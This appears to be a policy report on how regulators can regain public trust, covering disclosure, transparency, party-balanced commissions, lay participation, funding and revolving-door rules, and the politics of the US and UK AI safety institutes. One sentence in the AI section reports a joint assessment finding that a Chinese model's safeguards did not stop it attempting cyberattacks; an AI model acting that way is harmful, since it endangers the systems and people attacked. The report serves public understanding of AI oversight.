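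Regulation 2019/1381, which has applied since March 2021, addressed part of the complaint. Companies must notify EFSA when they commission a study to support an application, which makes it harder to quietly drop a study with bad results. EFSA publishes the studies early in its assessment, except for a limited set of trade secrets, and invites comments from anyone who has other evidence. The European Commission can also ask EFSA to commission its own studies in exceptional cases. But companies still pay for most of the research on their own products, which many of the petitioners objected to.

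The notification rule addresses a real problem. In 2023 the Swedish researchers Axel Mie and Christina Rudén examined 35 studies of effects on the developing brain that pesticide companies had given the US EPA, and found that the companies had not disclosed nine of them to the EU authorities. Those studies predate the law. Very few citizens would ever compare regulatory files themselves, so the law will affect public trust mostly through specialists who read the files and report what they find. Trust could fall if they report faults that the law was meant to expose.

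There is little evidence that the law has raised trust. In EU-wide surveys, the share of people who trusted EU institutions for information about food risks rose from 58% in 2019 to 66% in 2022. But trust in national authorities rose by about as much, although the law changed EFSA's procedures much more than theirs. The second survey also took place only a year after the law began to apply. The law requires the Commission to assess EFSA's performance every five years, starting in 2026, but good performance would not show that public trust had risen.

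A more open process did not end the argument over glyphosate either. The application to renew its approval predated the new transparency rules, but the European Food Safety Authority still consulted the public on a draft and published its background documents. In July 2023 it reported no critical areas of concern. National governments twice failed to reach the required majority for or against renewal that autumn, as they had in 2017. The Commission then renewed the approval for ten years, and campaigners challenged the decision in court. Many opponents dislike industrial farming or do not trust research that companies pay for, and publishing that research does not address either objection.

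### Declaring interests

Disclosing experts' interests can make their advice worse, as Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). In principle, disclosure should help people decide how much to rely on the advice and discourage experts from taking money they would be embarrassed to declare.

In one experiment, students guessed the value of the coins in a jar that they had seen only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had looked at it closely suggested a figure. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 when the guessers did not know about this incentive and about $24 when they did. Guessers who knew about the incentive allowed for it, but not enough. The average guess was about $14 with unbiased advisers, $17 with a hidden conflict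 of interest and $18 with a disclosed one, and guessers earned less when the conflict was disclosed than when it was hidden.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggest two reasons why advisers give worse advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. Advisers may feel entitled to exaggerate once they have warned people, which psychologists call moral licensing. They may also exaggerate more because they expect people to discount their advice.

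Disclosure can also make people feel pressured to follow advice they trust less. In later experiments by Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest felt this pressure because refusing the advice would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when a third party disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. An agency that publishes a register of its experts' interests therefore probably creates less of this pressure than a doctor who mentions a payment during an appointment.

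Advisers in the coin experiment also could not avoid the conflict, whereas a regulator's experts can turn down consulting work. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict, and disclosure rules led most of them to reject it so that they could report having none. Because the rules changed what advisers did, the gain did not depend on anyone reading the disclosures carefully.

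Disclosing industry ties can confirm what suspicious people already believe. In experiments, doctors and the public both thought less of research once they knew that a company was involved. An agency that starts publishing its experts' industry ties may therefore lose trust at first, even if the ties haven't changed. Political opponents can also use the disclosures. In March 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s health department published a searchable record of conflicts that vaccine advisers had declared since 2000. Three months later, he cited such conflicts to dismiss the whole advisory committee.

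Secrecy can also damage trust, as the World Health Organization found when it withheld the names of its swine flu advisers. Declaring a conflict of interest seems to work best when the agency also acts on it, for example by excluding the expert from the decision.

### Publishing what officials say to one another

Officials who know that the public will read their discussions should prepare better and find it harder to do favours for industry. They may also become afraid to change their minds, ask basic questions or disagree with the chair. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) tests both possibilities on the Federal Reserve committee that sets American interest rates.

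Federal Reserve staff had recorded the Federal Open Market Committee's meetings for years to help write the minutes, but most members did not know that the Fed had kept the transcripts. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the Fed revealed the transcripts and then agreed to publish them after five years. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought their words would stay private with what they said when they expected publication.

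Hansen, McMahon and Prat analysed the transcripts from Alan Greenspan's years as chairman with software that sorts words into topics. They compared newer members with experienced ones because newer members have more to gain from a good reputation and should react more strongly to publicity. After 1993, newer members covered more topics and cited more data when discussing the state of the economy, but they conformed more when the committee discussed what to do about interest rates.

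To see which effect was larger, the researchers measured how often other members later took up the topics a member had raised. By this measure, newer members became more influential after 1993, so the benefit of better preparation seems to have outweighed the harm from conformity. But influence is an indirect measure of whether decisions improved. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) studied the same change and found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with Greenspan.

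After a review by Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, the Bank of England tried to become more transparent without making its rate-setters' debates less open. In 2014, Warsh recommended that the Bank publish transcripts of their decision meetings after eight years, but keep their earlier, freer discussions private.

None of this research measured public trust in the Fed, and few people read five-year-old transcripts. Experiments suggest that seeing officials argue does little for public trust. Jenny de Fine Licht and colleagues (2014) asked people to judge new rules of conduct at a school. Explaining the reasons for the rules made people more willing to accept them, but describing the deliberations did not. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues point out that people often dislike watching politicians bargain. But Porumbescu and Grimmelikhuijsen (2018) found that people trusted a local government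 more after reading about its decision-making procedure. People may find a description of orderly steps more reassuring than a record of the argument.

### How large the gains are

The evidence supports explanations and useful data more strongly than disclosures of interests or deliberations, but even the better-supported kinds produce modest gains.

| What the agency publishes | Who trusts it more | Size of the effect |
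|---|---|---|
| Its decisions and reasons | The Dutch public, for schools and health care but not finance | About 2% of the variation in trust |
| An answer after a failure | Danes, when the regulator had been too lax | About half a point out of seven compared with silence |
| Useful data | Mainly Americans with Republican-leaning news | 18% trusted the CDC, against 12% without the link |
| A vaccine's drawbacks | Americans and Danes; British and American ethnic minorities | Trust rises; acceptance falls or rises with the wording |
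| Experts' interests | No clear gain; doctors and the public often mark down industry ties | Often negative at first |
| Deliberations | No gain from showing the argument; a possible gain from describing the procedure | Unknown for regulators |

Attributing the EPA's argument to Trump instead of Biden lowered Democrats' trust in its scientific evaluation by 0.37 standard deviations. In the Danish experiment, the gap between a good answer and silence was about as large. An agency might offset the effect of an unpopular president's name by explaining itself well, but only if it would otherwise have said nothing. Trust in the CDC fell 27 points in the Harvard poll, several times more than the CDC link raised it.

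Higher trust may not change what people do. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* reports an experiment that raised people's trust in science by about half a standard deviation. They were no more likely to say they would keep their distance from others or wash their hands, and their intention to get vaccinated was slightly lower. Briscese and Grignani, however, found more Covid-19 testing among people offered the CDC link, perhaps because the link also gave them a practical reason to get tested.

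Most of the experiments also concerned agencies that participants had no particular reason to think were captured. Before the Dutch experiment began, 63% to 70% of participants trusted each regulator to do its job well. People who believe that industry or a hostile party controls an agency may assume that it also controls what the agency publishes. Useful data raised trust among Americans who follow Republican-leaning news, which suggests that some skeptics can be won over. But openness would probably do less for people who object to who runs the agency, because they can read every document and still want different people in charge.

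## Do representation and independent appointment restore trust?

Some remedies go further than openness and change who makes an agency's decisions, who pays for them, and where officials may work afterwards.

### Party-balanced commissions

When Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914 to police monopolies and unfair business practices, a Senate committee wrote that the new body must not be open to "the suspicion of partisan direction". The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) quoted the line in a ruling on the commission's independence. Congress gave the commission five members with seven-year terms and allowed no more than three from the same party. More than half of the federal government's multimember agencies have a similar party limit (Feinstein and Hemel, 2018, *Partisan Balance With Bite*).

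The rule is meant to guard against political capture. Opposition commissioners take part in the agency's work and can alert Congress, the courts or the press if the majority distorts a finding. They also argue with their colleagues, which may keep a like-minded group from talking itself into extreme positions.

Presidents could get around the rule by choosing friends from the other party, and a 1976 Senate report accused presidents of both parties of doing so. Feinstein and Hemel tested the accusation by using campaign donations to place 578 people appointed to 23 agencies between 1979 and 2014 on a scale from −2 (most liberal) to 2 (most conservative). The average gap between Democratic and Republican appointees was 0.8 under President Carter and 1.9 under President Obama. Since the 1990s, presidents have mostly given the other party's seats to real opponents, probably because liberal Republicans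 and conservative Democrats had become scarce.

Whether balance changes decisions is much less clear, and Feinstein and Hemel call the question unanswered. Opposition members may feel loyal to the president who appointed them, or the majority may keep information from them. The nearest evidence is about judges. *Depoliticizing Administrative Law* (Sunstein and Miles, 2009) found that federal appeal judges voted most politically when presidents of one party had appointed the whole panel. This may not apply to commissioners, who, unlike these judges, are not appointed for life.

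### What the Supreme Court has left

Until recently, the law also protected FTC commissioners from dismissal by the president except for a specific fault, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld that limit in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities.

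On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so anyone who uses that power must answer to him, and he must be free to dismiss them. In the majority's view, the FTC uses executive power when it issues binding rules, enforces them and sues companies.

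The ruling covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now fire members of dozens of similar commissions at will. But in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court kept removal protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes that ruling as narrow and reports that the Court faulted the administration for not letting the governor argue her case.

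The Court did not define the limits of executive power. It left open whether Congress can still protect from dismissal the members of an agency that exercises no such power. A body that only investigates and advises would have the best claim to that protection, but the claim is far from safe. In May 2025, Trump dismissed a Democratic member of the National Transportation Safety Board, which can only make recommendations.

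The party-balance rules are still law, but they now do little to constrain a determined president. Joseph Kelliher, a former chairman of the federal energy regulator, explains why in Notice & Comment's *Implications of Trump v. Slaughter*. The rules cap one party's seats without reserving any for the other, so a president can dismiss the opposition's members and leave their seats empty, or appoint independents or a lifelong ally who changes party just before the nomination. Some commissions can operate with a single member, as the Commodity Futures Trading Commission did for more than a year. The Washington Times (2025) reported that when a reporter asked in March 2025 whether Trump would appoint Democrats to such bodies, his press secretary answered "No".

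The Senate could refuse to confirm a president's nominees until he also names some from the other party. Courts would be less help. Another article in Notice & Comment points out that someone the president never appointed would struggle to prove the personal injury a lawsuit requires. Kelliher also expects presidents to challenge the balance rules as a limit on their power to appoint.

Congress could instead make it harder for a commission to act without the minority party. The Congressional Research Service suggests minimum attendance rules or requiring more than a bare majority. On a commission split three to two, a four-vote rule would give the minority a veto. Such rules can lead to deadlock, for which the Federal Election Commission is known. It has six seats and needs four votes to act, and it lost its quorum in spring 2025. Presidents used to fill the opposition's seats from a list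 that party's leaders in Congress supplied, but *The Federal Election Commission After Slaughter*, published by Executive Functions, describes that custom as steadily weakening.

The *Slaughter* majority argued that presidential control keeps officials accountable to voters. This constitutional argument doesn't depend on polls, but there is little sign that presidential control makes people think better of an agency. In *Legitimizing Agencies* (2024), Feinstein had more than 9,000 Americans read about a rule on payday loans, truckers' hours or air pollution and rate its legitimacy. Some read that expert staff had written the rule and that politicians could not dismiss them for disagreeing. Others read that the president had called for the rule and could dismiss the agency's head at any time. Reading about protected experts modestly raised these ratings, while reading about presidential control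 had no consistent effect.

Merely handing an issue to a commission does not seem to help either. In four survey experiments in *Attitudes toward Delegation to Presidential Commissions* (2017), public approval was the same whether the president acted directly or delegated the matter.

### Does party balance make an agency look partisan?

Giving seats to parties publicly labels the members as partisans. Sunstein and Miles raised this worry about proposals for mixed panels of judges, who might come to think of themselves as party representatives because the rule treats them that way. People who see a commission vote three to two might likewise conclude that its findings are partisan.

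If looking political reduces trust, it may do so among supporters of both parties. *Politicization Undermines Trust in Institutions, Even Among the Ideologically Aligned Public* (Clark, Isch and colleagues, 2023) examined trust in 40 institutions, comparing people who thought an institution leaned their way with people who thought it leaned the other way. People who saw an institution as more politicised tended to trust it less, even when they thought it leaned their way. People who already distrust an institution may be quicker to call it political, so this comparison can't show which comes first.

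Still, it fits what happened to American health agencies, where Republicans' gains in trust after 2025 were much smaller than Democrats' losses. Something similar happened to trust in science during the pandemic. A researcher interviewed in Issues in Science and Technology's *Who's Afraid to Share Science in Their Listserv?* describes a collapse among Republicans and a temporary rise among Democrats. A government that fills an agency with its own supporters therefore probably can't count on increased trust from its side to make up for the trust it loses elsewhere.

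None of this tests party-balanced commissions directly. A one-party commission might look worse than a mixed one, even if a commission without party labels would look best. Norway comes close to having mixed commissions without labels. Forum and Hesstvedt (2025) compared the names of more than 15,000 members of its advisory commissions, supposedly made up of neutral experts and interest groups, with those of election candidates. A quarter of the members had party ties, and the parties' shares broadly followed their seats in parliament.

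Another way to avoid party seats is to require the parties to agree on each appointee. Judges of Germany's constitutional court need a two-thirds vote in parliament, so the government usually has to find candidates that some of its opponents can accept. The parties still take turns proposing names, but the judges are less identified with one party than in the United States. The method can fail when the parties cannot agree. In July 2025 a planned vote on three judges was called off after members of the governing coalition turned against a candidate.

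### Lay members and rival interests

Lay members address a different suspicion, that experts and companies settle matters among themselves. The BSE inquiry favoured including lay people on expert committees that advise on managing risks. In the United States, most of the FDA's drug advisory committees have a consumer representative who votes and an industry representative who does not. Britain went further by giving lay members half the seats on its medical regulator, the General Medical Council, from 2009.

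One vote among many rarely decides anything. Imagine a committee of 14 experts and one lay member, in which each expert votes yes with probability *p*, independently of the others. The lay member's vote matters only if the experts split seven to seven, and the probability of that is

3,432 × *p*⁷ × (1 − *p*)⁷

where 3,432 is the number of ways to choose seven people from 14. If the experts are evenly divided (*p* = 0.5), the lay member decides 21% of votes. If they lean clearly one way (*p* = 0.8), the figure falls to 0.9%. Three lay members who voted together on a committee of 15 would decide 61% of the even votes and 7% of the lopsided ones. Real experts influence each other, so these figures are only a guide, but they suggest that a lone lay member has to make a difference in other ways, by asking awkward questions or dissenting in public.

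There is little direct evidence on whether lay members raise trust in regulators. The closest comes from American police forces, some of which let a civilian board review complaints against officers. *Does civilian oversight impact police legitimacy* describes an experiment in which 2,503 people read about cases where a board and the police chief agreed or disagreed about an officer's misconduct. The board generally did not make the police seem more legitimate, but it made the process seem fairer to some people, particularly those who already thought badly of the police. When the board contradicted the chief, trust in both could fall. This is a problem for lay oversight, because a board that never disagrees with the experts looks like a token.

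A stronger version of the idea lets rival interests help write the rule, much as Ayres and Braithwaite proposed. Feinstein and Walters (2026), in *Valuing Administrative Democracy*, tested it on 5,805 Americans, split about evenly between Trump and Harris voters. Participants read that the Federal Aviation Administration was considering raising the retirement age for airline pilots from 65 to 75.

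In the first experiment, each person read one description of how the agency made its decision and rated the agency on eight qualities, including trustworthiness and fairness. In the second, people chose between pairs of processes that also differed in how long they took.

| How the agency involves outsiders | Average rating (1–7) | How often people chose a process with this feature |
|---|---|---|
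| Staff write the proposal alone | 4.42 | 40% |
| Anyone may comment | 4.57 | 52% |
| An official "public advocate" comments | 4.75 | 53% |
| A panel of ordinary people | 4.76 | 48% |
| Comments from a deliberately balanced range of groups | 4.88 | 60% |
| A panel of airlines, unions, safety advocates and passengers | 4.88 | 62% |

Combining the panel of rival interests with public comments produced the best result, 5.05. This was about half a standard deviation above the result for an agency that decided alone, and the difference was somewhat larger than the effect of the president's name on Democrats' trust in the citrus experiment. The combined effect of the panel and comments was larger among Harris voters (0.75 points) than among Trump voters (0.50), but clear in both groups.

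People liked this panel even though airline executives sat on it, which suggests that people object to industry influence partly because it is one-sided or hidden. Executives may seem less likely to capture a regulator when they have to argue with unions and safety advocates in front of a mediator than when they meet officials alone.

Delay gradually made every process less appealing. The effect became noticeable at about two years of added delay, but people still preferred the panel of rival interests to a quick staff decision until the delay reached between four and eight and a half years. People are likely to be less patient with an actual delay than with one described in a survey.

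The first experiment deliberately omitted which party ran the agency, and few people have strong feelings about pilots' retirement. Someone who distrusts the administration might assume it had picked compliant "safety advocates". The researchers also described the process to everyone, whereas most people never hear how an agency made a rule. Feinstein and Walters consider this lack of awareness the main obstacle to gaining public trust through participation.

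### Communities with their own experts

A seat on a panel does little for people who can't check what the company tells them. Sweden addressed this problem when it was looking for a place to bury nuclear waste. The nuclear industry's waste company, SKB, developed the plans. Municipalities that let it investigate a site could claim money to examine the plans from the state-run Nuclear Waste Fund, which reactor owners pay into through a fee on the electricity they produce. The municipalities used the money to hire staff and advisers, hold public meetings and question SKB. From the mid-2000s, environmental groups could also claim money to review the plans.

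The municipalities could also refuse. Voters in Storuman and Malå, two northern municipalities, rejected further investigation in referendums in 1995 and 1997, and SKB left. The search then narrowed to Oskarshamn and Östhammar, which already had nuclear plants. SKB chose Östhammar in 2009, its council voted in favour in 2020, and the national government approved the plan in January 2022.

The municipalities had their own advisers but did not come to treat the regulators as opponents. Oskarshamn adopted the principle that the national authorities were its experts, and used its own money mainly to press SKB for clear answers, so local scrutiny probably added to the regulators' authority. It also gave critics a hearing. Some researchers argued that the copper canisters meant to hold the waste could corrode faster than SKB expected, and in 2018 an environmental court told the government that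 doubts about the canisters remained. Östhammar called off a referendum planned for that spring.

The Swedish case is encouraging, but it doesn't show that paying for independent advice led people to accept the site. Both finalist municipalities had lived with reactors for decades and depended on them for jobs. In 2009 the nuclear companies also agreed to invest up to two billion kronor in the two municipalities, most of it in the one not chosen for the site. Swedes also trust their public institutions more than most people do.

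French nuclear sites have local information commissions. The government encouraged them from 1981, and a 2006 law strengthened their legal basis. Local politicians hold at least half the seats, and environmental groups, trade unions, business and independent experts hold the rest. The commissions can question the operator, test the local environment and order their own studies. At Fessenheim, near the German border, the local commission brought in scientists critical of the nuclear industry to examine a reactor during its ten-year inspection in 1989.

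French commissions can't veto anything, and their budgets depend largely on local councils and the nuclear regulator. Their association has long complained that they never received the share of nuclear taxes that the 2006 law made possible. A commission that can't afford to investigate the questions it raises has close to a token role. France and Sweden differ in so many ways that comparing opinion in the two countries would not show how much the money or the veto mattered. The veto probably mattered a good deal, since it gave SKB a reason to satisfy the municipalities' advisers, and French operators have no such reason.

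### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly replaces interest groups with ordinary people, chosen by lot, who hear evidence and make recommendations. This addresses the suspicion that everyone involved in a decision has a stake in the outcome. Members often become more confident in the process, but an assembly can restore trust in an agency only if it also persuades the millions of people who did not take part.

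Feinstein and Walters' experiments had mixed results. A panel of ordinary people raised the aviation agency's rating by about a third of a point, but participants chose it less often than a panel of rival interests (48% against 62%). Its advantage over a fast decision by staff also disappeared after a delay of about two years. Participants may doubt that a random group can judge pilots' health, or they may like having someone on the panel who has their interests in mind.

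American voters in states that have tried real citizens' panels are warier. In the Citizens' Initiative Review, about two dozen randomly selected voters study a ballot proposal for several days and write a short statement for other voters. Már and Gastil (2021) found that voters leaned towards distrusting such panels, though people of colour, poorer people and younger people trusted them more. Explaining how the panels worked did not raise trust. Telling people that the panel had heard balanced testimony from both parties may even have lowered it, which supports the worry that party balance draws attention to partisanship.

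The panels' statements still improved voters' knowledge and changed some minds, beyond what the ordinary voter guide achieved. These effects hardly depended on whether people trusted the panel, so an assembly's arguments may be useful even to people who don't trust assemblies.

Ignoring an assembly can be worse than not holding one. Feinstein and Walters cite research in which a government lost legitimacy by disregarding a panel's recommendations, but regained some by explaining its reasons. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member citizens' climate convention "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them. In 2021 the convention's members rated the government's treatment of their work 3.3 out of 10.

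Ireland is the usual example of success. Its assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, and in May 2018 two-thirds of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. But Irish opinion had been moving towards legalisation for years, and the referendum gave everyone a say, which would not happen if a regulator called an assembly on a food additive.

### Who pays the regulator

Agencies depend on the firms they oversee when they are funded by fees, and on politicians when they are funded by taxes. A levy is meant to reduce both kinds of dependence by charging a whole industry according to a formula. The charge applies whatever the agency decides about any one firm, so no company can withhold its share in protest.

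American drug companies pay the FDA fees in return for review deadlines, which the agency negotiates with the industry every five years. In a 2008 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed the analysis. Even if Carpenter is right, the problem comes from the deadlines, which a tax-funded agency could also have. The fees also paid for many more reviewers.

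A levy does not free an agency from political control if politicians decide how much it may collect or spend. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it oversees, but Congress still sets that budget. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, created after the 2008 crisis to protect borrowers, draws its money from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote, but in July 2025 Congress cut the maximum it could draw by nearly half.

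There is little research on which arrangement people trust most. Doctors and the public rate research lower when they learn that a company paid for it, so a regulator funded by fees from its industry may lose the trust of people who learn about the fees. Sending a levy through an independent fund, as in Sweden, at least keeps the industry from choosing where its money goes.

### Where officials may work

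Cooling-off periods are meant to close the revolving door by barring officials from certain jobs for a while after they leave. Senior American bank examiners, for example, may not work for a bank they recently supervised until a year after leaving. Some agencies also apply a waiting period to people coming in. In 2017 EFSA, the EU's food regulator, adopted a two-year wait for experts with recent industry ties in their panel's field.

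Cooling-off periods make an improper deal harder, but they rest on the assumption that the hope of an industry job makes officials lenient. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) tested that assumption on lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the stock market. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the commission had generally pursued their cases harder than colleagues who did not, as Posner's argument predicts, with a possible exception for those based in Washington. But the public sees the job move and not the lawyer's case record, so a cooling-off period may reduce perceived capture more than it reduces capture itself.

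Independence rules make it harder to recruit experts. In a small field, most of the people who understand the technology have worked for the companies that make it, and a long ban on returning puts off younger recruits in particular. In 2007 Congress limited how many advisers with conflicts of interest the FDA could use. The agency then had trouble filling seats on its committees, and Congress removed the limits in 2012. Japan's nuclear regulator faces similar complaints about its no-return rule.

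An agency may also lose trust when it loses experts. *Citizens' perceptions of the legitimacy of independent agencies* reports an experiment in which Dutch citizens read about EFSA. They considered it more legitimate when its authority rested on expertise and less legitimate when it had a bad reputation. Expertise also reduced the effect of the bad reputation. Excluding everyone with industry experience may therefore remove one source of suspicion but leave an agency more vulnerable to later ones.

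Partial rules can avoid some of the loss of expertise. An agency can let a specialist with industry ties give evidence and answer questions but not vote, or hire people but keep them off cases involving their former employers. But such compromises rarely satisfy determined critics. In 2017 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory still counted 46% of EFSA's panel experts as having a financial conflict of interest, because it defined conflicts more broadly than the agency did.

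## AI safety institutes: who suspects them, and which designs answer the suspicion

An AI safety institute can't use fines, licences or mandates to enforce its judgments when people stop believing it. The American and British institutes also lack most of the protections older regulators have. Neither has a founding statute, a board with seats for rival parties, or an income that politicians can't cut.

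Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in November 2023 to do much the same job. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were crediting the British institute with finding several weaknesses in their latest models and the American one with finding none, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

### The American institute

The Biden administration put its AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government measurement laboratory with a long reputation for neutrality. House members still relied on that reputation in April 2026, when they asked for more money and called NIST a "trusted and impartial leader" (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026).

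The Trump administration has renamed the institute twice. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained at the time that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). In September 2026 President Trump ordered the government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

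CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Transformer counts about $15 million for CAISI, including part of a loan from a government technology fund, which makes the British budget almost six times as large. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

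In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the institute, but he lasted only four days. The department told the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that it had picked someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes the *Washington Post*, whose anonymous sources said instead that the White House forced Burns out because he had worked at Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and the administration had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

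The *Post*'s account is more convincing, because the department gave no reason for changing its mind. Burns would have been judging his former employer's models, so one could defend the removal as a guard against industry capture. But he had also worked at OpenAI, and none of these accounts mentions an objection to that.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after about three months, and Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found no public explanation. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been acting head since. In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote in one passage that Fall had resigned and in another that he had reportedly been ousted. Fall's departure is therefore weaker evidence of political control than Burns's.

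The evidence about publication is firmer. In June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on AI models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the officials feared that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people launch cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and they wanted the pause to last while agencies carried out a new executive order.

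That order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to set up a classified testing process. It also let the NSA's director decide when to share results with developers and researchers. Republican senator Ted Budd objected. In a letter his office published in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he asked the White House to let the institute publish "to the extent possible". He particularly valued its reports on security flaws in Chinese models.

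Some publication continued. In July the American and British institutes released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and reported that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. But Khanna complained that the American institute had reportedly stopped publishing what it learned about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, a subject the administration's own AI plan had called for it to study. An institute that publishes a warning about a Chinese model while holding back reports on American ones will look selective, even if officials had a good security reason for each decision.

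Outsiders also can't see the rules of the tests. The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had still not released it by 10 September, CBS News reported. Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

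In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director and one of the officials behind the pause in publication. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

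Critics of this arrangement fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding. But the White House has influenced who runs the institute, whom its officials answer to and what they may publish, which is enough to make suspicion of political capture reasonable.

Defenders of the arrangement reply that closeness to the president could give CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point about prominence. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The institute seems to have tested the technology days earlier, but according to Transformer its results had little influence on the decision, which the president's advisers fought over. Those advisers might have listened to an official who worked near them.

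The money had not arrived by November, though the arrangement was only weeks old. Closeness to the White House does not confer legal powers either. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that the president's new task force also has no statutory authority.

### The British institute

Britain's institute is close to the head of government too. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former AI chief from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. But it has kept publishing, so closeness to power doesn't have to silence an institute. Critics of the American institute probably have more reason to worry about the halt in its reports than about whom it answers to.

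Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the British institute, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. In February 2025 Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious crime and national security, not on bias or free speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society, criticised the decision to leave out bias. That dispute was about the institute's priorities, and neither main party has made its existence a partisan issue.

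The British institute has survived without legal protection. It is part of the science ministry, and ministers could close it or change its remit without asking Parliament. Companies also share their models voluntarily. In April 2024 *Politico* reported that most of the leading developers had not yet given the institute access before release, despite promising to cooperate when they attended Sunak's AI summit the previous November. Access improved later that year, when the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

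The institute also hires from the companies whose models it tests. Leung came from OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their expertise makes the institute harder to fool, but an ordinary observer would point to their careers as a sign of industry capture.

Published credit for finding weaknesses is similarly ambiguous. When Anthropic lists flaws that the institute found, the list shows that the testers got real access and reported bad news. But Anthropic decides what goes into its own documents, so readers learn about the flaws it was willing to mention, which it has usually had a chance to fix.

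### Whom the critics think the institutes serve

People who distrust these institutes disagree about who has captured them. Some suspect the AI companies, some suspect the party in power, and others suspect companies or campaigners who gain from alarm about AI.

The critics quoted by the Associated Press fear industry capture through the White House, with an administration friendly to technology companies softening what the testers report. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy instead. Some lawmakers worry that the Commerce Department's purpose of promoting business could conflict with an institute's duty to report dangers. Japan's economy ministry had a similar conflict when it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

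Support from companies can feed this suspicion. In June 2026 OpenAI called for a stronger institute, which may show respect for the institute's testers. But the House members who want to write the institute into law have also drafted a wider bill that would override many state AI laws. People who prefer strict state laws could suspect that companies hope to trade those laws for a friendly federal institute. OpenAI's motives are not public, so the suspicion is hard to confirm or dismiss.

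Suspicion of the party in power moved from Republicans to Democrats when the presidency changed parties. Lutnick's 2025 remark about censorship implied that Democrats had used AI safety as an excuse to control speech. In 2026 Khanna, a Democrat, demanded explanations for the director's ouster and the blocked reports. Budd's letter is an exception, since he is a Republican who asked a Republican White House to restore publication.

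The suspicion that alarm about AI serves companies seeking regulation has an older parallel in economics. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists on principle and the bootleggers for profit. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen applied this to AI, casting people who sincerely fear it as the Baptists and companies that want regulation to keep out competitors as the bootleggers. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's AI research team, made a similar accusation that year. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

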